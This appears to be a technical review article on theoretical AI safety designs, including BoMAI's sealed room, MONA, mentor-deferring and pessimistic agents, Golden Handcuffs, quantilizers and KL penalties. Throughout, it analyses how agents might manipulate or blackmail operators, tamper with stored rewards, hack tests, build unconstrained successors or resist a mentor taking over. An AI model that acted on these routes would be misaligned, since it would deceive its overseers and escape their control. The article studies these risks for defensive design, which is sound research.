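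The operator is there to reward work that a person has to judge, such as an argument or a research plan, and not as a safeguard. A program could give the rewards for tasks with checkable results.

The argument fails if information can leave the room early, so an appendix to the paper's 2019 version describes a building designed to prevent this. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete walls. A Faraday cage blocks radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams, and can see the screen but cannot reach the computer. If air enters either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. Cohen and his co-authors consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining, and think a nation or a large company could afford the building. They also consider whether an operator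 could send signals by blocking neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

### Choosing a model and calling the mentor

BoMAI weights and updates a huge set of world models much as AIXI does. Unlike AIXI, which plans with the whole mixture, it picks the most probable model at the start of each episode and follows the plan that this model predicts will earn the most reward before the episode ends.

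In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions instead. The probability of handing over an episode is

$$p_{\text{exp}}=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot\mathrm{IG}\}$$

where η is a constant and IG is the *expected information gain*, the amount by which BoMAI expects a mentor-led episode to change its beliefs about the world and about the mentor. For example, if such an episode would settle a question on which BoMAI is evenly divided, the expected gain is 1 bit, and with η = 0.1 the mentor takes over with a probability of 10%. Once BoMAI is 99% sure of the answer, the probability falls to about 0.8%.

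The design includes a mentor because an agent that explores by itself can be dangerous. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), the forum thread where he first presented the design, Cohen explained that the cleverer exploration methods he had considered suffer from "insatiable curiosity". An agent using one would have to try killing everyone to check whether that works as a cheat code.

Two theorems describe how well BoMAI performs. Both assume that the true environment μ and the mentor's true policy π<sup>*h*</sup> are among the possibilities BoMAI considers. The first limits its reliance on the mentor:

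$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_{\text{exp}}(i)^2\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}\;<\;\infty$$

Here *i* numbers the episodes, *w* is the prior, and Ent(*w*) is its entropy, a measure of BoMAI's initial uncertainty. Because this uncertainty is finite, BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of calling the mentor must go to zero. BoMAI may still never stop calling the mentor entirely. For example, a probability of 1/*i* in episode *i* satisfies the theorem, yet it leads to about 7 mentor-led episodes in the first thousand and 14 in the first million, and the total keeps growing without limit.

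The bound can also be very large, because its denominator is the joint prior weight of the true environment and mentor. If that weight is one in a million and η Ent(*w*) is 1, the bound is a million. This allows an average of up to four million episodes in which the mentor has at least a 50% chance of taking over.

The second theorem compares rewards:

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\big(V^{\text{BoMAI}}_i-V^{\text{mentor}}_i\big)\ge 0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

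*V<sub>i</sub>* is the true expected reward in episode *i*. In the long run, BoMAI does at least as well as the mentor would, whatever the task. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence. They speculate that BoMAI would do far better than any person, because it draws every possible conclusion from its observations. The theorem compares BoMAI and the mentor from the same starting point, so if BoMAI has already done irreversible damage, it only has to match what the mentor could achieve afterwards.

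### What the agent has to believe

The argument so far shows that outside power is useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI must also believe this, and it learns its beliefs from experience. Its rewards are stored as numbers in the computer's memory. In one world model, reward might be what the operator types, and in another, what the memory contains. This is the same problem as with the box and the camera. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit BoMAI's whole history. Under the second model, BoMAI could increase its reward by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes the stored rewards.

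Cohen and colleagues note that BoMAI's own model may contain a path from the agent's actions through the outside world to the current episode's rewards, even though the true causal influence diagram of the room contains none.

Their solution is a prior that favours models in which the outside world does not change during an episode. Each world model is a program with unlimited memory between episodes, when it can work out everything that has happened outside. During an episode, when it must predict observations and rewards, it can use only ℓ cells of memory. A model's prior weight is proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where the designer chooses β between 0 and 1.

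Suppose a dangerous model needs ten more cells than the true one and is otherwise equally probable. With β = 1/2 it starts with odds of 1 to 1,024, and with β = 1/100 the odds are 1 to 10<sup>20</sup>. As long as the two models make the same predictions about everything BoMAI does, experience will not change these odds.

A severe penalty also slows learning whenever a cruder model needs less memory than the true one. Suppose a crude model needs 50 fewer cells, and each episode doubles the odds in favour of the true model. With β = 1/2, the true model becomes at least as probable as the crude one after 50 episodes, but with β = 1/100 this takes 333.

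Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, tightened the penalty. A program can store information in its internal states as well as on its tape, so the newer prior counts each doubling of the number of states as one more tape cell.

### The memory assumption

A world model is *benign* if the quantity it treats as reward does not depend on anything outside the room that the current episode's actions can affect. Writing ν̂<sup>(*i*)</sup> for the model BoMAI selects in episode *i*, the safety theorem is

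$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big]=1$$

By choosing a small enough β, a designer can make it as likely as desired that, from some episode onward, BoMAI plans only with benign models.

The proof combines two results and an assumption. With probability 1, BoMAI eventually selects only models that predict the results of its own behaviour almost perfectly. If β is small enough, it also very probably stops selecting models that need more memory than the true one. The Space Requirements Assumption is that any model that predicts this well but isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. BoMAI therefore very probably ends up selecting only benign models.

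The first two claims are theorems, so the safety result depends on the third. Cohen and colleagues' intuition is that modeling a room and the world outside takes more memory than modeling the room alone. This is plausible if both models are equally detailed about the room. But a dangerous model only has to be accurate about what BoMAI actually does. It could be crude about how the operator would respond to messages BoMAI never sends, which might save enough memory to model events outside.

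If the assumption is false, and a model that identifies reward with the stored number needs no more memory than the true model, neither the penalty nor experience gives BoMAI a reason to reject it. BoMAI might then select this model and look for a way to get the operator to alter the stored number after leaving. If the dangerous model needs less memory than the true one, a smaller β increases the risk by favouring the dangerous model more strongly.

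Cohen and colleagues admit that the evidence for the assumption is weak. They took ten simple control tasks from a public leaderboard and, for each, found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Larger tasks generally went with larger networks. A pendulum task with 3 state variables needed a layer 8 units wide, and a walking task with 24 variables needed 400. A harder version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, needed 1,600, so the difficulty of a task matters as well as its size. The networks also had to perform the tasks, not predict what would happen in them. A better test would compare an environment with a second one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues found no such data.

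The theorem also doesn't cover the period before BoMAI settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early, perhaps from mentor-led episodes, that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems likely, but the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and a single successful act of tampering in this early period would break that assumption.

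The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a related objection to an earlier version of the design in the 2019 thread. He doubted that a result about the limit needed special treatment of memory. He argued that whenever a bad model leads the agent to take an action that is not optimal under the true model, the two models predict different results and the bad model loses probability, so it can mislead the agent only finitely many times. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that did not rely on the agent behaving dangerously in the meantime. Christiano was not convinced that the treatment of memory achieved this, since other flaws in a model could cause similar trouble before the limit. Cohen later replaced that version's prior and two of its assumptions with the memory penalty and the Space Requirements Assumption.

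### What fits in an episode

BoMAI is useful only for tasks an operator can judge without leaving the room. Wei Dai, another participant in the thread, gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because an operator who rushes to hospital ends the episode. Cohen accepted that BoMAI can be asked for an answer the operator finds plausible, but not for the true answer to a difficult question.

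BoMAI therefore has a strong incentive to manipulate the operator. Cohen and colleagues do not consider deception dangerous in itself, because people can discover a bad answer afterwards and try again. They suggest that a team fooled once could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against BoMAI's new proposal. This may help, but BoMAI will also choose that argument for how convincing it sounds.

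They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it would not care enough about the outside world to call the damage off. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator recognizes the threat. It is less reassuring if the operator leaves with a persuasive but harmful plan, because BoMAI has no motive to avoid causing harm outside, even though it has no motive to cause it.

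Cohen and colleagues propose two variants that might give more accurate answers. One puts two debating agents in the room with a judge, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. This removes the incentive to settle a debate by taking control outside. The other rewards the agent for making the operator better at forecasting. After each conversation, the operator states how probable some event is, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the outcome. If the event occurs, a forecast of 80% scores −0.22 and one of 50% scores −0.69. The outcome becomes known only later, outside the room, but the agent is designed to treat it as something its actions cannot influence. Without the room, this agent too would gain by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

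Few people might use BoMAI even if it gave good answers. Christiano objected that someone who relied on it would quickly fall behind in a world full of people with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen doubts that many developers would put up with the inconvenience of the box, and adds in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that many of them may want agents that plan over the long term. BoMAI cannot, for example, run a company's factory for a year.

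### Short horizons without a box

Developers can also shorten an agent's horizon without sealing it in a room. Cohen's essay rejects most of the safety proposals that OpenAI and DeepMind had made by 2022, but exempts those that are essentially myopic agents. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, 2025) describes a myopic training method aimed at multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action pays off only because it makes a later one possible.

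Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. Training under *MONA* credits an action only with its immediate reward. That alone would produce an agent with no foresight, so the reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing the action's results, because feedback from them would bring back the incentive to hack them.

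Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes a program that has to pass them. An overseer gives a reward of 0.2 for weak tests and 0.8 for thorough ones. The program will later earn 1.0 if the tests are weak and 0.3 if they are thorough. Ordinary training favours weak tests because their total reward is higher (1.2 versus 1.1). Myopic training favours thorough tests because it counts only the reward for the tests themselves (0.8 versus 0.2).

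BoMAI can plan freely within an episode, and the room contains the episode's consequences. *MONA* needs no room, but the agent's foresight comes from the overseer. Its long-term plans are therefore likely to be about as good as what a thoughtful overseer would approve, which is close to what Cohen expects of any agent trained on people's judgments of how promising its actions look. The agent can also still fool the overseer within a single step. *MONA* hypothesizes that a series of steps is usually harder to evaluate than one step of the same length, because each response from the environment creates new branches, but it acknowledges that a very long or consequential single step is also very hard to evaluate. Lengthening the steps to get more useful work from the agent therefore makes the overseer's job harder.

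## Pessimism, mentors and staying close to human behaviour

Most long-term work requires an agent that plans far ahead. Such an agent has to learn about a world in which some mistakes are permanent, and nobody can be sure what an action does until someone tries it. Cohen, Hutter and others have proposed agents that let a trusted mentor do the exploring, treat anything new as dangerous, or stay close to what a person would do.

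### Why thorough exploration is fatal

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that environments are *ergodic*, meaning an agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and studies *asymptotically optimal* agents. In any computable environment, such an agent eventually does about as well as any agent could from its current position. This standard is lenient, because an agent stuck in a trap where every policy earns 0 counts as optimal.

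Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent guaranteed to meet it will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that the agent permanently loses any real chance of destroying itself. Incapacitation would severely handicap an advanced agent in the real world, since even a pen gives a person that ability.

Suppose the agent presses a certain button nine times and then never again. Some computable environment is identical to the real one except that the tenth press brings maximum reward forever. The agent's history fits both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and misses the maximum reward in the second, which means it is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The same reasoning works for any number of presses and any computable plan, so an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all of them has to try every computable plan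 infinitely often, as long as the occasion for it keeps arising. If one plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand attempts.

The proof assumes that the real environment never offers the agent a prospect of permanent near-maximum reward, since an agent with that prospect could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time have the same problem even without this assumption.

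The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. It may decide not to explore if it expects to lose too much reward by doing so. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and a second action either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 is then 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries it again. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because a different prior could lead AIXI into a trap.

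Their own proposal, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. Like the boxed agent, it hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from it. Eventually it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never calls on it. They tested an approximation on a ten-by-ten grid in which about a fifth of the squares held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

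The test was favourable because the mentor already had the information that mattered most. Mentee's guarantee also covers only exploration. When Mentee acts by itself, it simply maximizes expected reward, and a wrong generalization can still lead it into a trap.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, made the agent cautious in its own choices too. Their agent lists its world models from most to least probable and stops once they cover more than a fraction β of its beliefs. It then judges each plan by whichever of these models is least favourable to it:

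$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here 𝓜<sup>β</sup> is the set of listed models and *V* is the expected reward of policy π in model ν. Suppose β is 0.95 and the agent has four models with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%. The first three cover 96%, so the agent ignores the fourth. A routine plan is worth 0.6 in all three, while a bold plan is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0.1 in the third. An ordinary Bayesian agent would choose the bold plan, but the pessimistic agent compares the worst-case values, 0.6 and 0.1, and chooses the routine plan.

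An agent like this would rarely discover anything on its own, so it needs a mentor. At each step it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and estimates how well the mentor would do under those models. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

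Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as the agent's sending an email to the White House. For any such event *E* that is not too hard to compute, the agent's hypotheses include a copy of the true world in which *E* brings a reward of 0 forever. As long as *E* has not happened, the copy and the true world make identical predictions, so no evidence counts against the copy. If β is high enough to keep the copy on the list, any plan that causes *E* at once has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then finds another plan or calls the mentor. The probability that it is ever the first to cause *E* is at most

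$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where *w*(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment and *c<sub>E</sub>* is the copy's weight as a fraction of that.

If the true environment has a prior weight of one in a million and *c<sub>E</sub>* is 1/1,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.999999999%. Letting the mentor act for a long initial period would help, because the true environment gains weight as evidence comes in. If its weight reached one half before the agent took over, a β of 99.9995% would be enough.

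The mentor only has to avoid causing the bad event. The designers do not have to define it, and the mentor does not have to recognize it. This is an advantage over having a person veto dangerous actions. People avoid causing many complicated disasters simply because they would never think of the steps, and they might not notice an agent taking them.

Pessimism may also remove the agent's reason to deceive the camera in the experiment with the sheet of paper. A pessimistic agent that finds both the distal and the proximal model plausible judges the test by the distal model, in which the deception gains nothing. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument, and warn that a reassuring argument needs more rigour than a worrying one. The protection would also be fragile. If the display and the camera ever disagreed by accident, the agent would see which one its reward followed, and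 might no longer find the distal model plausible.

Cohen and Hutter show that the agent can outdo its mentor in a simple case where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. For harder tasks, they say that people "very often" miss patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real, which a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit. But the safety bound above requires far more pessimism than 99%, and an agent that insisted on near-certainty to nine or ten decimal places would find much less to exploit.

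### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect more simply in their Golden Handcuffs agent, published in April 2026. Like AIXI, the agent maximizes expected reward under a universal prior, with no search for worst cases. It only ever receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also includes worlds where the reward can fall to −*L*, where *L* is a large number the designer chooses. The agent learns to expect good rewards in familiar circumstances, where it has little more to gain and a great deal to lose. A designer could get the same effect by keeping the prior's range at 0 to 1 and compressing all true rewards into the top of that range, between 0.999 and 1 for an *L* of 999.

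At each step *t*, unless a mentor is already in the middle of a turn, the agent's program does the following:

- If the best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action for this step.
- With probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>, a mentor picked at random takes over for a longer turn, so that the agent can learn from it. The length of the turn grows with the logarithm of *t*.
- Otherwise the agent carries out its own best plan.

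Suppose *L* is 999, and the agent chooses between a routine that yields a reward of 0.8 per step and a new plan that should yield the maximum reward of 1. The agent thinks the routine has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a reward of −999 forever. It puts that chance at one in a thousand for the new plan, because nothing like the plan has ever happened. Values are discounted averages per step, so a steady reward of 0.8 has a value of 0.8.

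| Plan | Promised reward | Chance of −999 forever | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999999 × 0.8 − 0.000999 ≈ 0.799 |
| New plan | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 − 0.999 = 0 |
| Best plan in a wholly unfamiliar situation | 1 | 1 in 500 | 0.998 − 1.998 = −1 |

Each value is the promised reward times the chance of avoiding disaster, minus 999 times the chance of disaster.

The agent keeps to its routine. If the worst possible reward were 0 instead of −999, the routine would be worth 0.8 and the new plan 0.999, so the agent would choose the new plan. With a worst reward of −999, it would choose the new plan only if it put the chance of disaster below about 1 in 5,000. In the third row, every available plan is at least that risky, so the predicted value reaches −1 and a mentor takes over.

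These probabilities come from the universal prior. A program that copies the true world until some event first happens, and then gives −*L* forever, is longer than the true world's program by roughly the number of bits needed to describe the event. If the description is short, the program has a fair amount of weight, and no experience before the event can reduce that weight relative to the true world's program. Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by the length of the shortest program that could read through the agent's history and halt at exactly the present moment. If that program is short, the future may plausibly differ from the past.

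This measure does not depend on whether the novelty matters. For example, step 1,000,000 has a short description regardless of what is happening, so if *L* is large enough, a mentor will take over at that step for no practical reason.

### What the handcuffs guarantee

Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether an event *E* has just occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

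$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent's own planning never triggers *E* until a mentor has done so. *C* is a constant that depends on the programming language. If *K*(*E*) + *C* is 30 bits, *L* has to be about a billion, and each further bit doubles it.

The restriction weakens as mentors cause *E* more often. If *L* is a thousand times the minimum, mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences of *E*. After that, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it. A mentor who does something risky a few times without bad consequences therefore gradually makes that action available to the agent.

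Describing a real catastrophe in terms of an agent's actions and observations might take thousands of bits, and even 1,000 bits would require an *L* of about 10<sup>301</sup>. The agent may still avoid such a catastrophe with a smaller *L*, because a plan that leads there will often involve a simpler event that has never happened before, such as the first message to an unknown computer. But this isn't guaranteed, and a mentor may already have caused the simpler event.

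Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on the agent's regret, measured as the expected number of steps, out of the first *T*, at which its prospects are worse than its best mentor's by at least ε. For any ε above 0, this number grows more slowly than *T*<sup>2/3+ε</sup>, so such steps become a vanishing share of the total. The comparison starts from wherever the agent is and leaves out mentors that the program almost never picks. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent had one mentor and a guarantee only in the limit, with no rate.

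The constants make this rate less reassuring, because the full bound on the sum of squared shortfalls includes a term 6(*L* + 1)<sup>2</sup>*T*<sup>2/3</sup>. No shortfall exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below *T*. When *L* is 999, that takes more than 10<sup>20</sup> steps, or billions of years at a thousand steps a second. The agent may do far better than its bound, but safety calls for a larger *L*, which weakens the bound further.

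Mentors would also be needed often for a long time. With the schedule used in the proof and a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor's turn lasts about 230 steps around step one million, and the agent acts for about 99 steps between turns, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. Their share falls to about 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. A designer could choose a schedule that uses mentors less, but would then need a new proof.

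Ebtekar and Cohen discuss other limitations. The agent is uncomputable, and even the computable version of the 2020 design is very slow. The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it will also not attempt a good achievement that is beyond all its mentors and has a short enough description. The mentors have to be safe even when they take over partway through something another policy started.

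The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who took over from the original agent might be unable to stop it. Building a first successor is unprecedented, so the safety theorem should cover it if the event has a short enough description. This protection disappears if the mentors routinely write and launch other AI systems, as many software engineers now do.

A subtler problem is that the agent may have an indirect reason to prevent a mentor from taking over, even though it plans as if it would never yield to one. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it to an agent that believes its off switch does nothing. Such an agent would not guard the switch, but it might learn that people dismantle machines that seem to be off, and look for ways to stop them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because its own predictions trigger the handover, so nobody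 has to press a button.

### Quantilizers and KL penalties

A designer can also limit how far an agent departs from human behaviour. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor analysed in 2016, starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans people would come up with. It ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If people would choose a disastrous plan one time in a million, a quantilizer with a *q* of 1% chooses it at most one time in 10,000, however high its expected reward.

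The factor of 1/*q* applies to each choice. An agent that quantilizes ten actions in a row with a *q* of 1% could make a particular sequence 100<sup>10</sup> times as likely, so the designer should apply the method to whole plans. The guarantee is also only as good as the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution favours short programs, and the plan with the highest reward is harmful and takes ten bits to describe. The base distribution gives that plan a probability of 1/1,024, so a quantilizer with a *q* of 1/1,000 would choose it about 98% of the time.

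Developers of language models more often use a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one policy departs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The KL divergence measures, in nats, how much evidence the behaviour *x* gives an observer, on average, that it came from the new policy π and not the base policy π<sub>0</sub>. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain requires a divergence of 13.8 nats. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent can make a behaviour certain only if the base policy gives it a probability of at least 1 in 22,026. Allowing a behaviour that the base policy rules out would make the divergence infinite.

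In training, the developer typically subtracts the KL, multiplied by a constant *b*, from the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy under this objective is the base policy reweighted by reward, with each behaviour's probability proportional to π<sub>0</sub>(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*b*). The base policy acts as a prior and the reward as evidence. The reweighting can be drastic. When *b* is 0.1, a behaviour with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 and a reward of 1 rises to a probability of about 96% if everything else has a reward of 0.

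### Why an uncertain imitator constrains so little

In practice the base policy is a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this undermines the safeguard. Good training makes the imitator give a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but safety requires it to give almost no probability to what people would never do. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator is unsure and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that matches the imitator also takes the action 1% of the time, so its KL divergence is zero from the imitator but infinite from the people.

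An imitator has most reason to be unsure in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator with a universal prior. One of its hypotheses is that people behave as they always have until some event *E* first happens, and then start maximizing the agent's reward. This is absurd as psychology, but it fits every observation made before *E*. Its program is only slightly longer than that of an ordinary model of people, so the imitator has to give it some weight. An agent can wait for *E* and then act on that hypothesis. For any target value *v* below the highest achievable, Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy exceeds *v* while its KL from the imitator, in bits, is at most

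$$d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)$$

The terms are, in order, the lengths of programs for some fixed machinery, the reward objective *U*, the event *E*, and a number that combines the target with the probability ξ(*h*) the imitator gave to the history so far. If they add up to 30 bits, the agent can switch to near-optimal reward-seeking using about 21 nats in total, however long it continues. The last term is the hardest to estimate and could be large for a long and irregular history.

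The bound does not depend directly on how much the imitator has learned. More data can help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

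Replacing KL with another measure of distance may not help. They show that with total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, even if the base policy perfectly imitates a trustworthy person. KL at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. After each of the student's replies, a second, smaller model scored how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the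 whole conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish the pattern. Further silence then used almost none of the budget, because Mixtral itself predicted more of it. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less reliably.

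Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers' conversations would go this way, with the teacher silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the agent was further from real human behaviour than its 10-nat budget suggests. They also had GPT-3.5 compare transcripts, and it chose the untrained model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the KL per token was lower. Developers who watch only the average KL per token could therefore miss a permanent change of behaviour.

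The experiment supports one part of the argument, that an agent can, with little penalty, push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would not follow. It does not test the claim that the best ways of getting reward are simple, because silence is simple whatever the reward function. The harm was also mild, and a reward function that gave nothing for an empty reply would have removed this particular strategy.

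### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic, using a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator considers a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, and action B probabilities of 70%, 80% and 100%. The imitator gives A 0% and B 70%. The remaining 30% is the probability that it asks the person what to do.

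If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then within the same KL divergence of the person, which ordinary imitation does not guarantee. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". By including less probable models, a designer can make the true model as likely as desired to always stay in the set.

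The drawback is that somebody has to answer the agent's questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum, so the probability tends to zero, but it can do so slowly. For example, a probability of 1/√*t* at step *t* is consistent with the theorem and leads to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. The agent may also find that no policy fits its budget, in which case it has to stop and ask.

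Nobody has a practical version of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible models, but they would not rely on this where a catastrophe is possible unless there were a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. Models trained on similar data could easily miss the same ones. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits what an agent can achieve, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

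The designs make different demands on the people who would build and supervise them:

| Design | What it assumes | What its designers proved | What a real version would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | The mentor explores safely | It eventually matches the mentor and rarely calls on it | A separate safeguard for the agent's own choices |
| Pessimistic agent | The mentor never causes the disaster, and a program can detect it quickly enough | As for Mentee; it is also probably never the first to cause the disaster | A way to find improbable world models that still matter |
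| Golden Handcuffs | Mentors are safe wherever they take over, and the disaster has a short description | It does worse than its best mentor on a vanishing share of steps, and is never the first to cause the disaster | Reliable estimates of very small risks in new situations, and mentors on call for a long time |
| Quantilizer | The base distribution rarely produces disasters | It makes any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely | A trustworthy distribution over whole plans |
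| KL limit with a Bayesian imitator | The imitator has learned from trustworthy people | A near-optimal policy can stay within a modest limit, so the safeguard can fail | Only existing methods, for an approximate version |
| KL limit with a pessimistic imitator | The person never attempts the disaster, and the true model of the person stays in the set | The limit is at least as strict as one based on the person | A practical pessimistic imitator, and people to answer its questions |

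## Whether results about AIXI carry over to finite systems

The guarantees for pessimistic agents and for the Golden Handcuffs agent rely on a universal prior, exact Bayesian updating and unlimited planning, none of which a real system has. The warning that an agent would seize control of its reward requires only that the agent consider that its reward might be whatever its camera records, and test this competently. The danger may therefore carry over to finite systems more easily than the remedies, since pessimism fails if a system never considers the improbable world that matters. But AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on its prior, and nobody knows how to choose the right one.

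### Priors that dictate behaviour

When a predictor uses Solomonoff's prior on a sequence that a program could generate, changing the programming language that defines the prior adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a false belief about the actions it doesn't take.

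Their main example is the *dogmatic prior*. Take any policy π that a program can carry out, and imagine an environment ν that behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect until the agent departs from π. From then on, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The dogmatic prior produces the mixture

$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ξ is an ordinary universal mixture and ε is a small number. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can shift the balance between them. The agent keeps a belief of 1/(1 + ε) in ν. Departing from π is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε) per step, even if it would bring the maximum reward whenever ν is false. AIXI will follow π as long as ξ predicts that π will earn more than ε.

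With ε = 0.01, AIXI assigns 99% probability to deviating from the policy π leading to hell, where it gets zero reward forever. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right and the others wrong. AIXI will follow π and earn 1/3 per step on average, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. It would deviate only if it expected π to earn almost nothing.

The dogmatic prior is still universal, since it gives every computable environment some weight. It need not look very distorted either. With ε = 0.01, a program for the ordinary machine needs only seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Translating in the other direction takes about as many bits as describing the ordinary machine, π and ε, so a limit on translation length might not exclude a dogmatic prior for a simple policy. Leike and Hutter hope that researchers will find a principled way to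 rule out such unnatural machines, but the best-known attempt failed.

Another of their examples, the *indifference prior*, applies to an agent that counts rewards over only a fixed number of steps. The prior's universal machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits at the start of each program. Every scrambling is equally likely, so the agent's actions don't change what it expects, and every policy is optimal. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops the resource-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

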